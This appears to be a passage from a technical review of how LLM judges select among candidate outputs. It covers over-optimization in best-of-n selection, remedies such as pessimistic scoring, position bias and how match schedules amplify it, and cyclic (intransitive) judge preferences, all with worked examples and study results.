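Suppose the guesses centre on the right answer with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's target is off by 1.5. One guess has an expected squared error of 1. Picking the better of two by the judge's scores reduces it to 0.93, because even this judge rejects some wild guesses. But with a very large pool, the judge picks a guess almost exactly on its target, and the error approaches 1.5², or 2.25. The best number of candidates, k, is therefore finite. If the judge's target were exactly right, the error would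 keep falling in proportion to 1/k².

Halder and Pehlevan also vary how strictly the system follows the scores. It selects each guess with a probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the *temperature*. A temperature near zero gives best-of-k, and a very high one gives random choice. With an imperfect judge, the best temperature can lie in between. The best judge at such a temperature has a target slightly beyond the truth, because selection moves the result only part of the way to the target and the overshoot offsets a bias in the generator's guesses.

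Halder and Pehlevan show that, for any kind of output, gentle selection helps when higher scores go with smaller losses. Stricter selection can make results worse if the outputs with large losses also have the scores furthest from the average.

Halder and Pehlevan tested the predictions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct answering GSM8K problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct as the judge. They found both a best number of candidates, k, and a best temperature. A more detailed judging prompt lowered the best temperature but left the best k about the same. With a much better judge, one trained to check mathematical steps, errors fell almost steadily as k increased, but only in proportion to 1/k^0.187. Doubling k therefore removed only 12% of the remaining errors, compared with 75% under the ideal 1/k² law. Halder and Pehlevan call the agreement qualitative, which seems right. The experiment supports the predicted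 shape of the curves but can't be used to calculate the best k for another system.

### Pessimistic selection

One remedy is to trust high scores less when there is reason to doubt them. Huang and colleagues do this by limiting how strongly selection can favour any output. Each candidate gets a weight based on how far its score exceeds a threshold t:

weight = max(0, (score − t)/β)

The method sets t so that the weights average 1, then selects a candidate with probability proportional to its weight. Most of the weight goes to the highest-scoring candidates when β is small, and it spreads across more candidates as β increases. Unlike in best-of-n, the maximum weight doesn't keep growing as more candidates are added.

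In the three-output example, β = 0.035 puts the threshold at 0.5 for a very large pool. The system then picks a good output 86% of the time and a worthless one 14% of the time. Expected quality is 0.86, better than best-of-n achieves at any n, and a larger pool doesn't reduce it. But expected quality depends heavily on β, falling to 0.73 with β = 0.01 and 0.65 with β = 0.1. The theoretically best β depends on the judge's error and on how well the generator covers good answers, neither of which a developer usually knows.

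On GSM8K with the smallest reward model, this method turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain. Across three sets of problems and four reward models, it beat best-of-8,192 in 8 of 12 cases, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192. Best-of-n with a well-chosen, smaller n would have been a stronger baseline.

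Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this approach is too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers, including good ones. They instead subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score. To set the penalty, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. When the network predicts poorly, the answer is probably unlike those it has seen, and the answer's score drops.

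They generated answers with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained the penalty network only on GSM8K. The table gives the highest accuracy at any pool size, followed by accuracy with 512 candidates:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
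| Lowest penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty clearly reduces the decline. But on the two sets of problems it wasn't trained for, the best results came from ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer. This reflects how poor this reward model was more than how the two signals should be combined.

Yu and colleagues' method assumes that the judge's worst mistakes are on unusual answers and that correct answers look fairly typical. In the three-output example, if the worthless 1% looked unusual and the penalty lowered their scores by more than 0.2 points, the good outputs would outscore them, and expected quality with 64 candidates would be almost 1. If the good outputs looked just as unusual and lost the same amount, the penalty wouldn't help. It also doesn't help when the judge overrates a common style of answer, such as long ones. Yu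 and colleagues prove that their penalty improves on best-of-n, but only in a linear setting with strong assumptions.

### Fewer candidates or a stronger judge

Capping n is the simplest remedy and needs no new model, but the developer has to know roughly where quality peaks. In the three-output example the right cap is about 16, but it would be about 38 if the worthless outputs were ten times rarer and replaced by mediocre ones. To find the peak, a developer has to label the winners at several pool sizes, including the largest one planned. Even then, a single cap is a compromise across prompts. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where over-optimization begins for an individual prompt.

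A stronger judge can raise the peak. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compared reward models that output a score directly with reasoning models that first wrote a long analysis. The study covered three generators and seven sets of problems, mostly in maths and code. Reasoning judges choosing from 8 candidates beat direct judges choosing from 64 by 4.3% to 6.6%, for about the same total computation. On code, the direct judges over-optimized heavily and the reasoning judges less so. In these tests, using computation for better judging therefore helped more than using it for more candidates. The study didn't cover tasks without checkable answers, such as creative writing.

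This remedy assumes that the judge is stronger on the outputs it will compare. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's outputs differ from those the judge will score. They study reinforcement learning, but best-of-n has a similar problem because it selects the highest-scoring outputs, and training the generator on the winners would shift its outputs further from the benchmark's.

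The judges tested by Huang, Halder, Yu and their colleagues had at most about 7 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the strongest current models. Stronger judges will probably work with larger pools of candidates, but these experiments can't establish how much larger. A developer can check whether a system is near its limit by labelling the quality of a sample of the highest-scoring outputs from a pool much bigger than the system will use. If quality falls as scores rise, the system is already close to the point where adding candidates makes the selected output worse.

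## Position bias and how match schedules turn it into wins

When a judge compares candidates, the order in which it reads them can change its verdict. *Position bias* is the judge's tendency to favour a place in the prompt, or *slot*, regardless of which candidate is in it. Its effect on the final choice therefore depends on the match schedule, which determines which candidates get the favoured slot and how often.

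### Telling position bias from noise

Suppose a judge picks A over B, then picks B when the two swap places. Position may have decided both verdicts, but the judge might also have changed its answer with the order unchanged. To distinguish position bias from this random variation, an experimenter has to repeat the same prompt as well as swap the candidates.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, did both with 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. Their questions came from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, and DevBench, a set of software development tasks. They used three measures:

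- *Repetition stability* is the share of repeated runs of one prompt that give the most common answer, averaged over prompts.
- *Position consistency* is the share of pairs on which the judge reaches the same verdict about the candidates in both orders.
- *Preference fairness* gives the direction of the bias, from −1 (always the first slot) to 1 (always the second). The formula simplifies to the number of inconsistent pairs that favour the second slot minus the number that favour the first, rescaled.

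On MT-Bench, GPT-4o had a repetition stability of 1.00 after rounding but a position consistency of only 0.76. It almost never changed its answer to an identical prompt, so noise can't explain why it reversed its choice on 24% of pairs when the candidates swapped places.

Repeatability alone can make a biased judge look reliable. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, with a score of 0.992, and also among the most position-biased.

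A swap test without repetition is harder to interpret, because random noise also produces inconsistent verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped 1,120 pairs of answers and found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen-3-4B and 76% for Llama3-8B. A judge choosing at random would be inconsistent on half of the pairs, or two-thirds if it could also declare ties. Noise alone can't explain Llama3-8B's rate, but it could in principle explain the other two.

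### Separating the preference from the slot

Judging both orders also makes it possible to measure the bias. Gondara and colleagues asked judges for one of five verdicts, from +2 if the response in slot A was much better to −2 if the response in slot B was. Let q be the judge's preference for a candidate over its rival, and b its bias toward slot A. The preference changes sign when the candidate moves to slot B, but the slot bias doesn't:

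candidate in slot A: margin = q + b

candidate in slot B: margin = −q + b

Half the difference between the two margins is q, and half their sum is b. If the margins are +2 and +1, for example, q is 0.5 and b is 1.5. The judge slightly prefers the candidate, but the slot matters three times as much. (This b is not the offset b from the opening section.)

Judging a single pair in only one order cannot separate q from b. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove the equivalent result for log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. Five-step verdicts do have limits, so the additive model can fail when a judge already gives the strongest verdict.

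Gondara and colleagues measured b on 500 comparisons per judge. It was −0.33 for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which favoured slot B, and +0.89 for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, which favoured slot A. With the bias removed, Nemotron's preferences correlated at only 0.10 with the reference's quality differences, compared with 0.44 for DeepSeek's.

Each judge also compared each of 4,000 responses with itself, where only a tie makes sense. Nemotron declared a tie 42% of the time and usually favoured slot A otherwise. DeepSeek declared a tie 96% of the time and Qwen almost 100%, even though both showed a measurable position bias when comparing different responses. This test can therefore expose a strong bias but can't rule out a moderate one.

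### How the bias varies

In Shi and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, judges' position consistency ranged from 0.57 to 0.82. Results also varied by task. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.57 on MT-Bench and 0.23 on DevBench, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no overall preference for either slot on MT-Bench but favoured the second on DevBench. Most of these judges are now old, and some newer ones do much better. Gondara and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soumik that put the bias of frontier judges at 0.04 or less.

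Even so, recent judges can have a large position bias when the candidates are similar. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian, all to about the same length. Four judges then chose the better summary in 1,200 pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. Swapping the order flipped between 24% and 53% of the choices, depending on the judge and the prompt. Some of these flips may be noise, because two of the judges didn't always repeat their answers to identical prompts.

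The direction of the bias depended on where the article was. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first slot in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, though in one of them by only a percentage point. A developer who measures the bias under one prompt layout can't assume it will hold under another.

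The direction of the bias can also vary between pairs in the same dataset. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) tested three models on five datasets. In one case, a model was consistent on 37% of pairs, favoured the first slot on 30% and favoured the second on 33%. Averaging over the dataset would show almost no position bias, because the two preferences nearly cancel, even though position affected 63% of the pairs.

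Speaking order in a debate can have a similar effect. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Assuming judges always chose one of the two sides, the first speaker won 63% of the time when it was right and 59% when it was wrong.

Listwise judging creates more ways to be inconsistent because there are more slots. When Shi and colleagues went from two candidates to three, GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0.70 to 0.34. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because three verdicts have to agree instead of two. Position can still have little effect on which response wins. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five responses, and the chance of ranking first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending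 on the slot. Without bias, it would be 20% for every slot.

### Why close pairs suffer most

A candidate wins in both orders only if the judge's preference for it is larger than the slot bias. If the preference is smaller, whichever candidate is in the favoured slot wins each time.

The Bradley-Terry model gives the same pattern for noisy verdicts. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good candidates 60% of the time. A candidate that would win 70% of the time without this bias wins 78% of the time when shown first and 61% when shown second, a gap of 17 points. For a candidate that would win 90% of the time without the bias, the gap is only 7 points.

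Shi and colleagues found that verdicts were more consistent when the two candidates differed more in quality. But part of this relationship follows from how they measured quality. They used each candidate's win rate under the same judge and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. Many inconsistent verdicts therefore push every win rate toward 50%, which makes the candidates look close in quality.

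Zarei and colleagues found that the summaries on which judges flipped were hardly more alike than the others, with an average text similarity of 0.876 compared with 0.868. But text similarity doesn't measure similarity in quality, and nearly all of these summaries were close paraphrases. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't find a difference in quality, which fits the results but remains a hypothesis.

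Selection systems produce many close pairs because the candidates often come from one model and later rounds of a knockout tend to match strong candidates with each other.

### How a schedule turns bias into wins

In a hypothetical knockout between eight equally good candidates, the program lists them from 1 to 8, pairs neighbours, and always puts the earlier one in the first slot. The judge picks the candidate in the first slot 60% of the time.

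Candidate 1 has the first slot in all three of its possible matches, so it wins the tournament with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%. Candidate 8 always has the second slot and wins with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. A fair draw would give each of them 12.5%. The imbalance grows with the number of rounds:

| Candidates | First-listed wins | Last-listed wins | Fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
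| 4 | 36% | 16% | 25% |
| 8 | 21.6% | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 13.0% | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| 64 | 4.7% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The first-listed candidate is 1.5 times as likely to win as the last-listed when there are two candidates, and 11 times as likely when there are 64. The schedule amplifies the bias because the same candidate benefits from it in every round.

Comparing every pair once doesn't solve this if the program keeps the listing order, because candidate 1 still has the favoured slot in all its matches. In a round robin among four equal candidates, with the same 60% bias and random tie-breaking, the first-listed wins 36% of the time and the last-listed 16%, almost exactly as in the knockout.

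Gondara and colleagues' tournament used this kind of schedule. Among prompts with four candidates, DeepSeek selected the last-listed one 44.6% of the time and Nemotron selected the first-listed one 67.5% of the time, against 25% by chance. List order was almost unrelated to quality. If the candidates were equal and the one with the most wins were selected, the favoured slot would have to win about 67% of matches for DeepSeek and 83% for Nemotron to produce those shares. DeepSeek's bias of only a third of a point on a scale from −2 to 2 was enough to nearly double the last candidate's share.

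### Random order

The easiest remedy is to assign the slots at random. Every candidate in the eight-way knockout then has a 12.5% chance of winning. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) describes a tournament that draws new random pairs in every round, so a candidate's place in the original list doesn't decide its opponents.

The order of the candidates has to change between queries, not just once at the start. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that runs its judge three times on the same list of candidate solutions to a visual puzzle without shuffling them. Any position bias can therefore affect all three runs in the same way. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), Katoch, Selby and colleagues argue more generally that extra comparisons can't remove a systematic bias that the analysis ignores.

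Randomising the order stops position bias from favouring any candidate in advance, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. Suppose the judge picks the first of two equal candidates 90% of the time, and A would beat B 70% of the time without the bias. With the bias, A wins 95% of the time when shown first and 21% when shown second. In random order, A wins 58% of the time, because the bias now acts as noise that hides much of A's advantage.

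### Both orders, with disagreement as a tie

Many systems judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same candidate wins both times. The machine translation system in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) also compares every pair of candidate translations in both orders, but it adds up the results, so a win in one order and a loss in the other cancel out. For eight candidates, this takes 56 judgements instead of 28.

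In a knockout, however, one candidate has to advance from each match. If a coin toss settles each disagreement, judging both orders selects each candidate exactly as often as judging once in a random order. When the two verdicts agree, either order gives the same winner, and when they disagree, tossing a coin is the same as picking one of the orders at random. In the example above, A still wins 58% of the time, but each match takes two judgements instead of one.

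Swapping therefore removes the systematic advantage of a slot, but chance can still decide a close pair. With the 90% bias, and with noise independent between the two queries, the verdicts disagree 77% of the time. When they agree, A wins 84% of the time. The second judgement is worthwhile if the system acts on whether the verdicts agree, for instance by sending disagreements to a better judge. It also helps in a round robin, where half-points for split verdicts make the totals less noisy.

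Another option is to keep judging both orders until one candidate leads. Vardasbi and colleagues did this with up to 12 judgements per order. The method was more accurate than a single swap and matched the accuracy of always using all 24 judgements, but needed only 3 to 9 on average. A judge's answers tend to be steady when its preference and its slot bias favour the same candidate, and mixed when they conflict, so repeated judgements reveal its preference. If the judge picks the favoured slot every time, the candidates stay tied.

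Letting the judge declare a tie itself is less dependable. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings. They counted it as disagreement when the judge chose a winner in one order and a tie in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on one of 1,200 pairs when the article came first, yet its disagreement rate between orders rose from 53% to 70%.

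Zarei and colleagues also had the judges assess one criterion at a time. With a forced choice, this alone raised disagreement in seven of eight settings. Having the judges write an analysis first and allowing ties then cut disagreement by 44% to 65% from that higher level. Compared with the original forced choice of an overall winner, the full procedure reduced disagreement in seven of eight settings and raised it in the other, from 28% to 36%. Much of the improvement came from ties, which judges declared in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons. They picked a consistent winner on only 9% to 29%. This may suit an evaluator who wants to avoid false distinctions, but a selection system would still need another way to choose a winner for most pairs.

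### Averaged probabilities

Counting verdicts discards information when the judge also gives a probability for each one. In the 90% example, the judge gives A a 95% chance from the first slot and a 21% chance from the second. Counting the more likely verdict in each order gives a tie, but A's average probability is 58%, so choosing the candidate with the higher average selects A every time. If the slot bias adds the same amount to the log-odds in both orders, this method always recovers the judge's underlying preference, however small. It requires the probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

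Averaging over both orders still understates how strongly the judge prefers the better candidate. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two candidates are close in quality, averaging multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality by about 1 − D², where D is the chance of picking the first of two equal candidates minus the chance of picking the second. If the judge picks the first of two equal candidates 60% of the time, D is 0.2 and 96% of the sensitivity remains. If it picks the first 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and only 36% remains.

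This shrinkage can't change the winner of a single pair under the model, but it can change the winner when a system combines several pairs or judges. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIAL* that the averaged probabilities generally don't fit any single set of Bradley-Terry strengths. Averaging the log-odds avoids the problem. In the example, the log-odds of 3.04 and −1.35 average to 0.85, which gives A its original 70% chance.

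### Statistical correction

A developer with many verdicts but no probabilities can estimate the bias by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that the first candidate wins = γ × (s₁ − s₂) + β

Here s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the candidates in the first and second slots, γ is the judge's sensitivity and β is its slot bias. Liu and colleagues fitted models like this to 65,208 judgements from four datasets. Including position reduced the error in predicting new verdicts, measured by log loss, by 14% to 23%. On MT-Bench, it also moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 to the top of a ranking of six models, matching the order from 1,689 human votes. Predictions of individual human votes improved only slightly, with log loss falling from 0.569 to 0.560.

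The match schedule determines whether position bias can be estimated. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons can reveal a position effect because a candidate can change slots. Comparisons can't separate quality from a preference for length this way, because each candidate keeps its length in every match.

Cai and colleagues give the exact condition for separating position bias from quality. The comparisons must link all the candidates and contain at least one loop around which the slot effects don't cancel. The shortest such loop is a pair judged in both orders. Another has A first against B, B first against C, and C first against A. The quality differences cancel around that loop and leave three times the slot bias. A strong bias would make A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, a cycle caused only by position. A knockout that judges each match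 once has no loops, so a developer can't separate bias from quality using its results for one prompt. A round robin in listing order does have such loops, so a developer could estimate the bias even from a schedule as unbalanced as Gondara and colleagues'.

Using a single β for each judge still assumes that the bias is the same for every pair. But Vardasbi and colleagues found that the favoured slot differed between pairs in the same dataset, so a correction based on the average would make some verdicts worse. Statistical correction also can't restore information missing from the verdicts. One judge in Liu and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first response in more than 99% of its judgements on swapped pairs, so the only useful fix is to replace it.

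## Intransitive preferences: cycles among candidates

A judge's preferences are *transitive* if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If it prefers C to A, the three candidates form a cycle, and its verdicts don't show which is best. Position bias can create cycles, but so can other causes, so judging each pair in both orders doesn't remove all of them.

### Hard cycles and soft violations

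A cycle is a *hard* violation of transitivity, since no ranking agrees with all three verdicts. A *soft* violation concerns the strength of the preferences. Suppose a judge picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. The obvious ranking is still A, B, C, but A should have a bigger advantage over C than over B. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that A would beat C 84% of the time. A weaker condition, *strong stochastic transitivity*, requires only that:

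if P(A beats B) ≥ ½ and P(B beats C) ≥ ½, then P(A beats C) ≥ the larger of the two

A judge meets this condition if it compares fixed strengths with independent noise of the same kind added to each. The judge in the example does not meet it, but its preferences still contain no cycle.

### Counting cycles

A judge that decides each pairwise comparison among three candidates by coin toss produces a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

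For larger sets, Kendall and Smith's *coefficient of consistency* compares the number of cyclic triples with the maximum possible. Suppose a judge compares every pair of n candidates once, and candidate i wins s_i times. In a transitive triple, exactly one candidate beats the other two, so the number of transitive triples is the sum of s_i(s_i − 1)/2. The remaining triples, T of them, are cycles:

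T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

coefficient = 1 − T/T_max

T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n and n(n² − 4)/24 for even n. The coefficient is 1 if there are no cycles and 0 if there are as many as possible.

Coefficients from pools of different sizes aren't directly comparable. Eight candidates form 56 triples, of which at most 20 can be cyclic. Deciding each comparison by coin toss produces 14 cyclic triples on average, which gives a coefficient of 0.3. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) shows that if a fraction r of triples is cyclic, the coefficient approaches 1 − 4r as the number of candidates grows. With hundreds of candidates, coin tosses would therefore give a coefficient close to 0, and a coefficient of 0.3 would mean that about 17.5% of triples were cyclic.

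### Three causes

Noise produces cycles mainly among candidates of similar strength. If A leads B by 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale and B leads C by 1, judging each pair once produces a cycle 13% of the time. With leads of 2, this falls to 3%. Judging each pair repeatedly and taking the majority verdict makes these cycles rarer, unless the candidates are exactly equal.

In Pokharel and colleagues' noise model, the share of cyclic triples falls as the number of candidates grows, because most candidates are then far apart. They suggest that real judges depart from this pattern, since the share stayed roughly constant when three small language models decided which people should get housing or emergency care first. This comparison is weaker than it looks because they varied the number of people by drawing random subsets from the same group. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple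 from the whole group, so the expected share would stay constant whatever caused the cycles.

Position bias is the second cause, and whether it creates a cycle depends on which candidate has the favoured slot in each match.

The third cause is weighing several criteria together. Suppose three criteria rank the candidates as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A | B | C |
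| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Suppose a judge compares outputs A, B and C in pairs and prefers whichever wins on at least two of three criteria: correctness, clarity and brevity. A beats B on correctness and brevity, B beats C on correctness and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. These preferences form a cycle, even though each criterion ranks the outputs transitively. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785, with criteria in place of voters. Guan and Du's tournament could produce such a cycle, because each of its judges votes on a single aspect.

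Adding up points avoids the cycle. If first place is worth 3 points, second 2 and third 1, and correctness counts double, A gets 9 points, B 8 and C 7. Rankings by total points are always transitive, but the winner depends on the weights.

A single judge can have the same problem if it emphasises different criteria at different times. If it picks one of the three criteria at random for each query, it prefers A to B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A. With one verdict per pair, the results form a cycle a third of the time. Repeating the queries and taking the majority for each pair makes a cycle more likely, because each majority tends towards the verdict the judge gives two-thirds of the time. Repetition can therefore help distinguish this cause from noise.

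### Several orderings in one model

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that many apparent inconsistencies arise in this way. They gave seven language models pairs of items from four sets of 50 and asked them to pick the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger US city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings.

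Even with the wording and the order held fixed, violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than noise around a single ordering would produce. This was true for every combination of model and task, so position bias can't be the whole explanation. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

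Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several orderings, each of them transitive:

P(A beats B) = Σ_k π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × σ(θ_k(A) − θ_k(B))]

Here π_k is the chance of using ordering k, θ_k gives the candidates' strengths under that ordering, α_k is the chance of answering at random, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The three-criteria example is a case with three equally likely orderings.

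In most cases, this mixture predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives. But multiple orderings didn't always reflect competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its dominant ordering. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, so this looks like a factual error.

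The evidence against a single noisy ordering is stronger than the evidence for these particular mixtures. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture used only one ordering, so something else must have caused the violations there. In two others it used nearly five, the most the method allowed, and in simulations the method recovered five orderings less reliably than four or fewer. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several orderings. None of the tasks involved choosing between answers to a prompt, although comparing jokes comes close.

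### Cycles in AlpacaEval

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured transitivity in judges directly. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which date from 2023 and are far behind current models, judged 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval, a varied set of instructions. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, and the study averaged the judge's probabilities.

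The first measure is the percentage of instructions on which the three preferences are inconsistent. An average between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie. Preferences that include ties can also be inconsistent, as when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. Only two of the 14 inconsistent patterns that three verdicts can form are cycles.

The second measure captures soft violations. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict each preference from the other two, then averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and observed preferences, which is zero when they match. If A always beats B and B always beats C, the first measure is the same whether A beats C 49% of the time or never, but the second is much higher if A never beats C.

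Xu and colleagues chose four sets of three models, based on how close the models were on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The table gives the share of instructions with inconsistent preferences, first counting near-even results as ties and then counting only cycles:

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
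| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| A far ahead of B, B close to C | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| A close to B, B far ahead of C | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| A close to B, B close to C | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

Inconsistent ties therefore account for most of the headline rates of 4–8% and 21–23%. GPT-3.5-Turbo often chose answers by their position, so averaging the two orders left many of its preferences near 50%. It had fewer cycles than GPT-4-Turbo on two of the four sets, but it did worse on the soft measure, at about 0.26 on every set compared with 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo.

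Position bias and inconsistency occurred together. On the set of three close models, GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 68 instructions, and swapping the answers changed at least one preference on 67 of them. It was inconsistent on only one of the 217 instructions where swapping changed nothing. This doesn't prove that position caused the other 67 inconsistencies, because when candidates are close, the judge's preferences are more likely both to flip after a swap and to form cycles through noise.

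Reducing position bias didn't always reduce inconsistency or cycles. When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned in writing before choosing, the number of instructions unaffected by swapping rose from 217 to 301. But the number of inconsistent instructions also rose, from 68 to 153, and the number with cycles rose from 23 to 47. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may conflict, but they didn't test this.

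### Cycles between whole models

Averaged over all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences contained no hard cycles among the 20 models. One appeared when the study used a single query in random order for each comparison: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

Soft violations remained, and they can change a ranking. AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against a fixed baseline model. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on 61% of places on average.

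The ranking of models can depend on the baseline even when the judge is transitive on every instruction. Suppose a judge ranks three models A, B, C on one instruction, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three instructions, as in the example with criteria. Dependence on the baseline is a good reason to use more than one opponent, but it is weak evidence that the judge is intransitive.

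Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry strengths brought the ranking closer to the human votes on Chatbot Arena. With answer length already corrected for, Spearman's rank correlation rose from 0.950 to 0.964 and Kendall's tau from 0.821 to 0.863. The length correction itself had raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation from 0.814 to 0.950, so correcting a consistent preference for long answers mattered more than removing the dependence on a baseline.

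### Newer measurements

Later studies report very different rates. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports that when judges compared long answers to questions, cycles appeared in 4.7% of testable triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In Zarei and colleagues' summarisation study, the highest rate among eight combinations of judge and prompt layout was 1.7%, and four combinations had no cycles.

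The two studies counted different triples, so these rates don't show that judges are more consistent about summaries. Jahan and colleagues left out a triple if the same answer won the first two comparisons, since the third then couldn't complete a cycle. A judge tossing coins would produce cycles in at least a third of the remaining triples, compared with a quarter of all triples. Zarei and colleagues kept a triple only if the judge chose the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. Between 117 and 365 of the 800 triples passed, and the filter probably removed many close calls, where cycles are most likely. Zero cycles in 117 triples is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

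Cycles can also affect many prompts even when their average rate is low. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge. But each document has 56 triples, so a rate of 2% means about one cycle per document on average. Across judges and criteria, 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle. In the worst case for coherence, 17 of a document's 56 triples were cyclic, more than the 14 expected if coin tosses had decided each comparison.

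Soft violations persist in more recent models, at least when they estimate what people would pay. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of someone's preferences and asked what price change would make that person indifferent between two offers, such as two flights. If B is worth $30 more than A and C is worth $20 more than B, then C should be worth $50 more than A. The study averaged 15 answers to each question to reduce noise, but the direct estimate for A and C still differed significantly from the sum of the other two estimates in 69% of comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8, 53% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 39% for GPT-5.5. The two methods clearly favoured different offers in at most 4 of 96 comparisons for any model.

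### Whether cycles affect the choice

Gupta and Kumar's results suggest that cycles do little harm to overall rankings. They ranked the eight summarisation systems by win rate, then again after reversing the fewest verdicts needed to eliminate every cycle. On coherence, this moved one judge's ranking closer to human scores and another's further away, and made no difference for the other two. Each change was equivalent to one pair of systems swapping places.

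Rankings of systems average over many documents, but a selection system must pick a winner for each prompt, so the location of a cycle matters more than the number of cycles. Suppose the judge's verdicts on eight candidates contain a single cycle. If the cycle involves the candidates in second, third and fourth place, the leader still beats all the others and is the Condorcet winner. If it involves the top three, no candidate beats all the others, and the selection rule or the match order decides the result. The coefficient of consistency is 0.95 in both cases.

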